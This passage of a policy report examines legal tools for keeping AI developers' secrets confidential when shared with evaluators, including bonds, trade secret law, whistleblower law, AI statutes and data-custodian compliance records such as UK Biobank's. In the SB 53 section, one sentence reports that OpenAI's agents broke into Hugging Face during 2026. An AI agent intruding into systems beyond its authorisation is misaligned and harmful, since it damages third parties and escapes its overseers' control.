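California law, which matters because several leading AI developers are based there, is somewhat more favorable to disclosers. Under § 1671 of the state's Civil Code, courts presume that a liquidated damages clause in a commercial contract is valid unless the party that broke the contract shows that the clause was unreasonable when the contract was signed. A developer that plausibly expected a large loss therefore has a good chance of enforcing the clause even if the actual loss is small. A sum chosen purely to deter, with no reasonable relation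 to any loss the parties could have expected, is still an unenforceable penalty.

English courts now treat a clause as a penalty only if its burden is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. The UK Supreme Court set this test in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015). Talal El Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with the buyer. If he broke that promise, he would lose the unpaid instalments of the price and could have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The court upheld both terms. In a case decided with it, the court also upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing from the overstay, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free.

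That test suits conditional disclosure much better. A data custodian has an interest in stopping misuse of patients' records, whatever its own losses are. The judges also accepted that a clause may aim to deter. They presumed that well-advised parties with similar bargaining power had judged the sum correctly, but that presumption might not cover a university team negotiating with one of the world's richest companies. A $7 million bond could be enforceable in London but mostly unenforceable in New York, so the choice of governing law may matter as much as the amount.

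These rules also apply to money paid in advance. Under § 374 of the Restatement, a party in breach can reclaim money it has already paid unless the amount kept is reasonable by the same standard. In *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), an appeal from Jamaica, the Privy Council ordered a seller of land to return a 25 per cent deposit, less any proven loss, because the customary figure was 10 per cent. A deposit still has a practical advantage, because the recipient has to bring the lawsuit and pay for it, and the money can't disappear in the meantime.

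Williamson suggests that a forfeited bond should go to a third party, so that the discloser has no temptation to invent a breach. The penalty rule could block this. A payment to a charity does not compensate the developer, so an American court could easily see it as a punishment. An English court might accept it if the arrangement plainly protected a legitimate interest.

Some arrangements can avoid the rule against penalties. In England the rule applies only to sums that fall due on a breach, so a developer could promise a completion bonus to evaluators that have complied with the restrictions, although a court would check whether this was a disguised penalty. A legislature can also require a bond and declare it forfeit in full. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), the US Supreme Court let Rhode Island keep a railway company's entire $100,000 bond without proving any loss, after the company failed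 to build its line in time. A court that orders a party to a lawsuit to keep documents confidential can punish a breach as contempt, because its power doesn't come from a contract.

### What trade secret law adds

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. According to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), this could cover an AI company's model architecture, training data, computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what doesn't work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability might qualify.

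The Act also enforces use restrictions. Someone who learns a secret under a duty to limit its use misappropriates it by using it outside those limits without consent. An evaluator that breaches this duty by using a secret to advise a rival is liable even if it never hands over a document.

The owner can recover its own loss and any further gain the wrongdoer made. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. Congress has thus authorised a punishment that a developer and an evaluator could not safely write into their own contract. In the running example, if a court based the award on the evaluator's $2 million gain, it could order the evaluator to pay $6 million. Including lost future work, the evaluator's expected loss would then be $1.8 million, almost enough to deter misuse. If the evaluator had only $4 million, its expected loss would fall to $1.4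 million.

Criminal law can punish people who have no money to lose. Stealing a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit carries up to ten years in prison. That threat can deter a dishonest employee who wouldn't have to pay a bond posted by their organisation. But prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, so the threat of prison does little to deter careless conversation.

Trade secret law has several gaps. It allows people to discover a secret independently or by taking apart a product, so a company that receives a researcher's warning about a flaw can say that its own staff had already found it. The law may not protect dangerous information that has no commercial value. A federal court also can't bar someone from working for a rival merely because of what they know. California voids most contracts that stop individuals from joining competitors, so a developer there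 generally can't forbid an evaluator's staff from later joining another AI company.

### Reports that a confidentiality promise cannot punish

Congress limited trade secret claims in 18 USC 1833(b) because an unconditional confidentiality promise would also protect a developer that was breaking the law. An individual is immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The violation need not be a crime. The section also protects disclosures in court filings made under seal.

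Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't claim extra damages or legal fees from the person it failed to notify. An embedded evaluator who works as an individual consultant therefore has a right to the notice. It is less clear whether the staff of an evaluation organization do, because they have no contract of their own with the developer.

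The immunity has three limits. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or the public, or reports of dangers that break no law, which matters when few laws govern AI models. It also protects against trade secret claims but doesn't expressly mention contracts. Courts often refuse to enforce an agreement that would stop someone from reporting crime, but an evaluator shouldn't have to risk $7 million on a court doing so. A bond agreement could state that protected reports never count as a breach.

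California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report certain dangers, even if those dangers break no law. A developer may not punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. But the law covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes outside evaluators and software engineers who come across a problem.

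The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, covering contractors and their staff as well as employees. It has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026. A person who follows its procedures isn't liable for disclosing trade secrets. The directive also permits publication in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger.

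Congress has considered similar protection. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security flaws or violations. A violation would include a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, so a report could be protected even if no other law forbade the conduct. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed up the bill in September 2026, but it was still pending in November. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a broader proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower provisions when it began in June. Its sponsors left them out of the narrower bill they introduced in July.

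### AI statutes

That narrower bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The table compares it with the EU AI Act and SB 53.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives confidential information | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Private auditors and verifiers, the Commerce Department and attorneys general |
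| For what use | Checking compliance and investigating serious risks | Reviewing incidents and summaries of risk from internal use of models | Judging whether developers follow their safety plans and whether the plans are adequate |
| Who may see it next | National authorities, and foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential | For incident reports, the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies | The public, after redaction |
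| If a recipient leaks | No fine on officials in the Act itself | No penalty in the statute | A verifier can lose its licence |
| If a developer refuses | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day |

**The EU AI Act.** Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the type behind chatbots. It can demand documents from a developer, stating why it wants them. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. Under Article 101, the Commission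 can fine a developer for refusing access or for supplying incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must secure them against attack and must delete them once they are no longer needed. These limits on collection and storage do little to stop an appointed expert from later using what they remember.

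Article 78 of the AI Act carries no fine for an official or expert who breaks it, but other EU law applies. The treaties bind officials to professional secrecy even after they leave, the Commission can discipline its staff, and the EU must pay for damage that staff cause while performing their duties. The AI Act does allow fines for one kind of recipient, the private "notified bodies" that certify high-risk AI products and must have procedures to ensure confidentiality. But these bodies don't evaluate general-purpose models.

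California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. It exempts these summaries, along with incident reports, from the state's public records law. Officials who pass incident reports to other parts of government must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, which leaves them much discretion. The law gives outside evaluators no right to enter a company or see its records.

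How much information the state receives also depends on which events the law counts as incidents. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without triggering SB 53's reporting duty. The law covers a narrow set of events centred on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and treats behaviour during an evaluation differently. The outside investigation of the break-in was voluntary, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report.

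New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where SB 53 generally allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a related safety law, in 2026. An Illinois bill that Hattingh reviewed in 2025 would have made developers hire an outside auditor at least once a year. A developer under such a requirement can't respond to unfavorable findings by ending outside access altogether, though it may still be able to choose a more lenient auditor next time.

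Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenues above $50 million would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own published safety plans. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also need an outside verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plans were good enough.

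The annual auditor and the verifier would both have a legal right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. But a developer could require the auditor to read files on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking, copying and removal. The developer's conditions for a verifier would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access. The bill doesn't apply the narrow-tailoring test to the annual auditor, so a ban on notes that greatly slowed an audit could be easier to defend against an auditor than against a verifier.

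The bill's penalties fall mainly on developers. A developer that denied a verifier access for a month could owe $30 million. A verifier that broke its own duties could lose its licence, which might be worse than any fine for a specialist firm, but neither the verifier nor the auditor would face a financial penalty under the bill for leaking a secret. The developer would have to rely on contract and trade secret law. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority already face dismissal and up to a year in prison under a separate criminal statute, 18 USC 1905.

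Another provision shields verifiers from lawsuits over losses that arise from a catastrophic risk of a model they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Congress would have good reason to include it, since few firms would accept the work if missing one danger could bankrupt them. But the wording may be too broad. If attackers stole a file from a careless verifier and used it, with the model's help, in a mass poisoning, the verifier might be immune from the victims' claims, yet it would still be liable to the developer if it let a commercial secret reach a rival.

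The bill could also affect bonds, because it bars a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. If the developer held the auditor's $7 million deposit, someone could argue that the auditor had such an interest, since it would need the developer's goodwill to get the money back. Having a neutral third party hold the deposit would reduce that problem.

State attorneys general could choose to receive verifiers' reports. The bill exempts reports disclosed to the Commerce Department from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but it doesn't expressly exempt states' copies from state public records laws. Many of those laws protect trade secrets, but a developer would have to check each one. A leak is also harder to trace when more people receive the reports.

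The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July. Its original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as state measures the bill targeted. On 19 November, Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, outlined changes that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors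 will have to reintroduce it.

State AI laws remain in force for now. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that attempts to override them have come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute. In December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

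### Who checks the redactions

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. Hattingh, writing about four state bills as they stood in September 2025, argued that such redactions could defeat the bills' purpose even if developers were honest. For example, if a developer invented an efficient test for a dangerous ability, and a competitor could copy it after learning the basic idea, the developer could lawfully remove the whole description. Readers then could not tell whether the test was any good.

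It is also hard to stop a company from redacting information because it is embarrassing. The company can often argue that the information is a trade secret, and usually only a court can settle whether it is, so the redaction stands if nobody can challenge it. SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can and to keep the original text for five years, but it has no procedure for contesting the redactions.

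Hattingh proposed barring developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing from the developer and considering other ways to word the disclosure. US rules on hazardous chemicals already allow challenges of this kind, including at the request of members of the public.

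The FRONTIER Act adopts part of the second idea. If an official thinks a redaction in a verifier's report is too broad, the Commerce Department must review it within 30 days and may read the full text in private. The bill provides no such review for redactions in the auditor's annual report. It is also inconsistent about how much of that report the department would see. One provision gives the department a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send it an unredacted version of anything the developer publishes with redactions.

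The bill has no public-interest exception. It would also let a developer redact material to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that may matter more than trade secrecy. This ground isn't unreasonable, because some details of a safeguard would help people get around it. But the reports are supposed to assess those mechanisms, and a developer could use this ground to hide a weak safeguard.

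Developers and their trade groups reply that the greater danger is too much disclosure. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the audits and data-sharing duties in the June draft could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Technical research cited by Goyal and colleagues supports this worry. It shows that outsiders with only ordinary access to a model's answers can infer some of its characteristics, extract training data and copy its abilities, so a detail that looks harmless to a regulator might not be.

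The industry's case is also stronger because an official who wrongly accepts a redaction can order publication later, but one who wrongly orders publication can't undo it. That is a good reason to let an official read the full text privately before anyone else does, but a weak argument against review itself. Hattingh's exception would also let developers withhold details on public safety grounds, and he suggests that a law could exempt model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the start.

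In the US, a government that promises to keep a trade secret may also have to pay compensation if it later publishes it, because the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing pesticide data could be a taking of property if the company had submitted the data while a law promised confidentiality. Publishing data submitted after the law stopped promising this was not a taking. The Court left Monsanto to seek compensation and did not forbid the disclosures, though summaries of the case sometimes imply that it did.

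Lower courts have occasionally gone further. In 2002, as Hattingh recounts, a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The court found that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy, even without an explicit promise, because the law had traditionally allowed it. Hattingh fears that unqualified protection now would create the same expectation for AI. A legislature that may want to publish evidence of serious risks would be wise to say so before it collects any.

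Besides publishing or redacting information, a developer can share it with selected groups. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments receive details of how developers build their models, and that governments, independent experts and other participating developers all see evidence of risks and safeguards. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions can be both a safeguard and a commercially valuable capability. Under SB 53, the developer first decides which group may read about such a technique, and that decision is usually final.

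## Compliance records of research data custodians

Custodians of health and genetic data have shared confidential records with outside researchers on conditions for almost two decades, which provides some evidence on how often recipients break use restrictions and what consequences they face. The parallel with AI is loose because a geneticist who strays from an approved project usually gains a publication at most, while an evaluator who misuses training records might gain a large sum from the developer's rival. But data custodians and AI developers both have difficulty finding out what recipients do with information after receiving it.

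### From application to expiry

Many custodians organise their checks around the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of a scheme the UK's Office for National Statistics published in 2003. One of them is UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic data, scans and health records from 500,000 volunteers. After people offered some of its data for sale in April 2026, UK Biobank (2026) published a board committee's review, which describes how the charity had applied each part of the framework.

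| Element | Question for the custodian | UK Biobank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is the proposed use acceptable? | Only health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Will these researchers follow the rules? | Background checks on researchers and institutions |
| Safe settings | Does the place of work limit misuse? | A contract with strict security requirements |
| Safe data | Could the records identify someone? | Removal of names, addresses and other identifiers |
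| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal personal records? | Review of researchers' publications |

Suppose a hospital team wants to use UK Biobank data to study whether poor sleep contributes to heart disease. Its institution must have a history of health research and operate in a country that isn't under UK, US or EU sanctions. The team describes the study, explains why it is in the public interest and says which class of data it needs. If UK Biobank approves, the institution signs a standard, non-negotiable three-year contract. The contract forbids it to pass the data to anyone else or to use them for anything except the approved research.

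The team then takes a training course and analyses the data on UK Biobank's cloud platform, where codes replace the participants' names. Every year, each institution on the project reports its progress, confirms who has access and attests that it is complying with the contract. When the project ends, UK Biobank compares the team's publications with the approved purpose and looks for authors who weren't on the application. The institution must delete any data it has downloaded and confirm the deletion.

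An output check should come between analysis and publication. A person or program inspects each file a researcher wants to take away, to make sure it contains results such as averages and not participants' own records. Enough published statistics, even averages, can allow an outsider to reconstruct personal records, so UK Biobank asks researchers to round totals and leave out very small numbers. AI models are a harder case, and the committee warns that someone might be able to prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them.

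Until 2026, UK Biobank had no output check of this kind. It read what researchers published, but this was unlikely to reveal whether anyone was selling the data. For years, its "safe setting" was the recipient's own computer, which the recipient promised in writing to keep secure. The committee defends this by saying that suitable secure environments didn't exist when UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. It also estimates that manual checking at UK Biobank's scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, which helps to explain why the charity waited for an automated system.

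### Genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has published an unusually detailed list of policy violations involving dbGaP, a database that links genetic data to information about people's health. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports that the agency had approved 42,292 access requests by 1 July 2018 and identified 38 violations, or 0.1 per cent.

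NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes 38 policy violations. Twenty began with mistakes by NIH or by the researchers who supplied the data. For example, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and one investigator submitted data from 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing. The other 18, about one for every 2,300 approved requests, were the fault of recipients or their institutions. In seven of these, a researcher did research that NIH hadn't approved. Another researcher emailed unencrypted data to colleagues, and another posted restricted information about participants on a public website.

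In 14 of the 18 cases, NIH suspended the researcher's access for between one and six months, after which the researcher could apply again. Nobody had to pay anything. The length of a suspension had little to do with the harm. Three researchers who published or presented findings before an agreed date lost access for six months, although NIH says such violations don't affect the protection of participants. The researcher who posted participants' information publicly lost access for three months.

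Self-reporting did not clearly reduce the penalty either. A researcher who told NIH about their own unapproved study was suspended for three months, as were four others whose entries mention no self-report. If self-reporting earns no leniency, a researcher who is unlikely to be caught would do better to keep quiet, since reporting the violation makes punishment certain.

NIH seems to have become more lenient later. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, obtained details of 40 violations that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite an NIH database in a publication, which GAO did not regard as a data management or security violation. The other 30 included seven cases of unapproved research, seven security breaches such as compromised servers, and three cases of access by people NIH hadn't approved. NIH imposed a penalty in eight cases, such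 as a suspension or a compulsory plan to correct the problem, and was still investigating nine in September 2024. It often didn't penalize researchers who reported a violation themselves and quickly corrected it.

The number of violations NIH recorded grew far more slowly than access to its data. NIH approved fewer than 4,000 requests a year on average up to 2018. In fiscal year 2023 it received about 47,200 requests for restricted data and approved roughly 78 per cent, or about 37,000. Recorded violations rose from between three and four a year to about seven. The earlier and later figures may cover different databases and treat renewals differently, so the tenfold increase in approvals is approximate. Even allowing for this, either researchers became much more careful or NIH missed a larger share of their violations.

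GAO's findings make the second explanation plausible. NIH doesn't check whether recipients encrypt the data or restrict access to their servers unless it has reason to suspect a problem. According to GAO's summary, NIH got its information from researchers' progress reports, their own admissions and whistleblowers. NIH officials replied that comprehensive checks would be difficult with so much research to oversee. In December 2025, the agency cited GAO's recommendation of closer monitoring when it proposed a new policy on restricted data in the Federal Register (2025). The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2022) had urged NIH to go much further by turning its "expectations" of researchers into requirements, backed by audits and by civil and criminal penalties.

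None of the 40 violations involved a "country of concern", the US government's term for certain countries it sees as security threats. NIH still told its access committees in April 2024 to reject all new requests from these countries. Almost all of those requests came from China. A few had raised doubts about who the applicants really were, and NIH said it couldn't properly review more than 2,500 such requests a year.

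### Audits of organisations that hold NHS data

England's health service inspects the organisations that receive its data. According to NHS England's *Data sharing audits*, auditors check whether an organisation is meeting its contract and its own security policies, and whether it uses the data for the agreed purpose. NHS England publishes the final reports, so an organisation that does badly faces at least some public embarrassment.

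Custodians can be slow to fix the problems that audits find. In March 2022, NHS Digital, which then ran the audits, spent just over a week examining how Belfast Health and Social Care Trust handled sensitive coded data, with interviews by video call. The trust sent in an action plan and supporting evidence between September 2022 and January 2023. NHS England reviewed them and concluded that the trust had not suitably addressed the findings. By contrast, NHS England formally closed a June 2023 audit of Barts Health NHS Trust and Queen Mary University of London.

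In 2022, the BMJ, a medical journal, reviewed the audits and found that hundreds of organisations had breached their agreements over seven years. None of them lost access. IET's *Hundreds of organisations failing to protect patient's high-risk data, says BMJ* reports that they included Imperial College London and the drug company GSK. In one case, local health commissioners let Virgin Care, a private company, receive identifiable patient data without NHS Digital's permission.

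These figures aren't directly comparable with NIH's, because NHS auditors count weak procedures as well as actual misuse, and an out-of-date security policy is much less serious than an unapproved study. But the auditors found hundreds of breaches by examining how organisations work, while NIH mostly waited for reports and confirmed 40 in almost six years. Different rules probably explain some of that gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

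One possible reason for the lack of withdrawals is that cutting off a university stops useful research, and cutting off a hospital or health commissioner could affect patients. Recipients can work this out, and a threat that would be too harmful to carry out adds very little to S, the amount that a recipient expects to lose if someone discovers a breach.

### UK Biobank in 2025 and 2026

The leaks that UK Biobank was trying to clean up in 2025 came from carelessness. Some researchers uploaded participants' data to GitHub, a code-sharing website, along with the analysis code that scientific journals often ask them to publish. GeekWeek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, says UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. GitHub removed hundreds of collections of files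 as a result, but copies stayed online elsewhere for a long time.

One of the exposed files listed hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's consent, the journalists used the person's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation to find their record. UK Biobank says it knows of no case in which a researcher or outsider has identified someone without that person's cooperation.

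To prevent leaks like these, UK Biobank's committee prefers to keep the data on the Biobank's own platform, so that researchers have no copies on their computers to upload by accident.

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings, most of which offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these was advertised as covering all 500,000 people. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the records.

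Since 2024, the platform had blocked researchers from downloading files that UK Biobank supplied, but it let them download files they had created. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered participants' records and then exported them this way.

Once staff had a sample of the data, they could usually trace it quickly. In the first case they posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and matched them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login. Staff traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had also used a registered researcher's account. On the deterrence condition, the charity did fairly well at attribution but poorly at detection. It already had controls for spotting exposed data, but an outside risk expert hired by the committee found that these controls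 had not alerted it to any of the listings.

Tracing leaked data to a project may not identify who leaked it. A screenshot in the remaining listing showed codes that UK Biobank had given to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital investigated and obtained a dataset from the seller, but that dataset came from a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank still banned Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner hospital, though it may reconsider when the investigation ends. If the two hospitals turn out to have kept their promises, the ban will have punished them wrongly, which weakens deterrence. UK Biobank also had to rely heavily on the hospitals' own accounts, which it couldn't independently verify.

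The bans affected the institutions more than the sellers, because neither the postgraduate nor the temporary employee had permission to use the data and so had no access to lose. The main contractual sanction fell instead on colleagues who may have done nothing wrong, much as the loss of a bond posted by an organisation would. The sellers may still face a harsher penalty, because the UK's data protection regulator is looking into whether a third party committed a crime.

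UK Biobank suspended everyone's access in April at the government's request, according to Computer Weekly's *Medical data of half a million Britons on sale in China*. Some researchers warned that they would miss thesis or funding deadlines. In mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) described a phased reopening as still to come, so thousands of researchers who had broken no rule lost access for longer than anyone NIH had suspended by 2018. A staged reopening was under way by December, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

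Researchers returning to UK Biobank's platform face stricter conditions. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* lists manual checks on files that leave the platform, compulsory two-factor login and automatic logout after 15 minutes without activity. Some researchers remain barred because they haven't removed participants' data from their private code collections. Caixin adds that UK Biobank will examine the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions more fully, and will monitor and punish violations more actively. In April, UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* promised the automated output check for around the end of 2026, but by June the committee expected it in 2027.

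The committee also reported that about 700 institutions whose contracts had expired had not confirmed, despite reminders, that they had deleted the data. This figure may be a better guide to ordinary compliance than the more dramatic ones in the report. Many of these institutions may have deleted the files and forgotten to say so, but confirming a deletion takes very little effort, and the contract already allowed UK Biobank to audit it. The committee now recommends audits focused on the riskiest cases.

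The campaign group medConfidential calls the review "neither comprehensive nor forensic" in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*. The committee was not independent, since its chair also leads UK Biobank's audit and risk committee and another member leads the committee that approves access. This is a reason to doubt its reassurances, such as its view that UK Biobank contained the incident rapidly. It is less of a reason to doubt its findings that deletions were unconfirmed and monitoring failed, because its members had no motive to exaggerate these problems.

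### European fines from 2029

The European Union has chosen much heavier sanctions for its European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health records across member states. Under Regulation 2025/327, researchers and companies will need a permit from a national health data access body to reuse personal health data. The permit will state the purpose, and the Regulation prohibits some purposes, including advertising and decisions about insurance premiums. Permit holders will work in a secure environment and may take away only results that contain no personal data.

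If a recipient breaks the rules, the access body can revoke its permit and exclude it from the system for up to five years. The recipient can also face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for using the data for a prohibited purpose, taking personal data out of the secure environment or trying to identify someone. For a drug company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €400 million. Each member state may decide whether its public bodies have to pay such fines, so a state university could face much less risk than a company for the same conduct.

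The Regulation also allows a penalty for each day of delay when a hospital or company deliberately obstructs access to data it must provide.

There is no compliance record yet, because most of these rules apply only from 26 March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genomic data, from 26 March 2031. The fines could deter violations even if the chance of detection is fairly low, at least among companies rich enough to pay them. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that legal rules of this kind also need practical oversight of what recipients do after they gain access. Inoue uses the UK Biobank sales to illustrate how little a review before access can achieve by itself.

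### Good conduct or weak detection

NIH's published count of 18 violations by recipients up to 2018 is consistent with very different violation rates. If NIH detected 90 per cent of violations, there were about 20 in all, and researchers rarely broke the rules. If it detected 2 per cent, there were about 900, or one for every 47 approved requests. The true rate can't be determined from the count alone, because the count depends on the number of violations multiplied by the chance of detecting each one.

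Random audits could help estimate how often recipients violate the terms. If auditors inspected 300 recipients chosen at random and found no violations, the true rate would be unlikely to exceed 1 per cent, provided the auditors could recognise a violation. GAO reports that one NIH programme, All of Us, does conduct random audits. The programme is collecting health and genetic data from more than a million people. Researchers must analyse the data on its platform, which automatically alerts staff when someone moves a large amount of data. The number and results of the random audits would be far more informative than NIH's list of violations.

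*The National Institutes of Health Needs To Improve the Cybersecurity*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general, found that NIH had not made sure the data centre for the All of Us research programme limited authorised users' access as its policies required.

The NHS audits come closest to a usable measure of how common breaches are, because the auditors look for problems and publish what they find about each organisation. To estimate the rate among all recipients, the NHS would have to choose some organisations at random. Audits that concentrate on suspicious or high-risk organisations use limited staff sensibly, but they exaggerate the overall rate.

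Another approach is to test a custodian's monitoring against breaches discovered in other ways. UK Biobank's monitoring missed all three sale listings. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate (a system that catches half of all listings would miss three in a row one time in eight), and all three were on the same website. The misses are still direct evidence of weak detection, which a count of detected violations cannot provide. A custodian could run the test deliberately by paying someone to advertise a fake dataset and timing how long its staff took to notice.

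NIH might be able to estimate the total number of violations from information it already has. It learns of violations through progress reports and whistleblowers, and the overlap between the two would suggest how many it misses. Biologists count animals in a similar way, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose progress reports reveal 20 violations and whistleblowers reveal 15. If 12 appear in both groups, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25, and NIH has found 23 of them. If only three appear in both, the estimate is 100, and NIH has found 32. The method assumes that the two channels work independently, but both probably pick up the most conspicuous violations, so the real total would be higher than the estimate.

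These methods detect only violations that leave a trace, such as a stored copy, an advertisement or a paper. NIH and UK Biobank can check researchers' publications against the approved purposes because researchers want to publish. A company that used an evaluator's memory of a rival's training records would have good reason not to publish anything about it.

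## Sanction records of trade agencies, courts and platform regulators

Trade agencies and courts routinely give a company's secrets to people who work for its opponents. A lawyer who has read one manufacturer's prices may advise a competitor the following year, much as an AI evaluator who has read a developer's training records may later work for a rival. These recipients usually have a stronger temptation to misuse what they learn than medical researchers do, but most of them could also be barred from their profession for it. Academics who get online platforms' internal data through the EU's newer access scheme have much less to lose.

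### The US International Trade Commission

The US International Trade Commission decides whether unfairly cheap imports are harming American producers. If American makers of steel pipe complain about a Korean exporter, for example, the Commission collects confidential prices and costs from both sides. The exporter's lawyers can't challenge the American figures without seeing them, so the Commission gives the lawyers access under an administrative protective order, which forbids them to share the figures with their client.

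The parties' lawyers may apply for access, as may economists and other consultants. A consultant must either work under the direction of a lawyer who has agreed to the order or regularly appear before the Commission on behalf of a party. The Commission's rules exclude anyone who advises a party on matters like pricing or product design, or is likely to, because that person could hardly avoid using a competitor's figures.

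The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024) lists the other conditions. Recipients may use the information only for the investigation and any court review of it. They must lock it away when they aren't using it and promptly report any possible breach. Within 60 days of the end of the case, they must return or destroy every copy and certify that they did. Each person with access must file a separate certificate, even if they work at the same firm. Failure to return, destroy or certify is one of the two types of breach that the Commission investigates most often. UK Biobank, by contrast, was still waiting for about 700 institutions to confirm that they had deleted its data.

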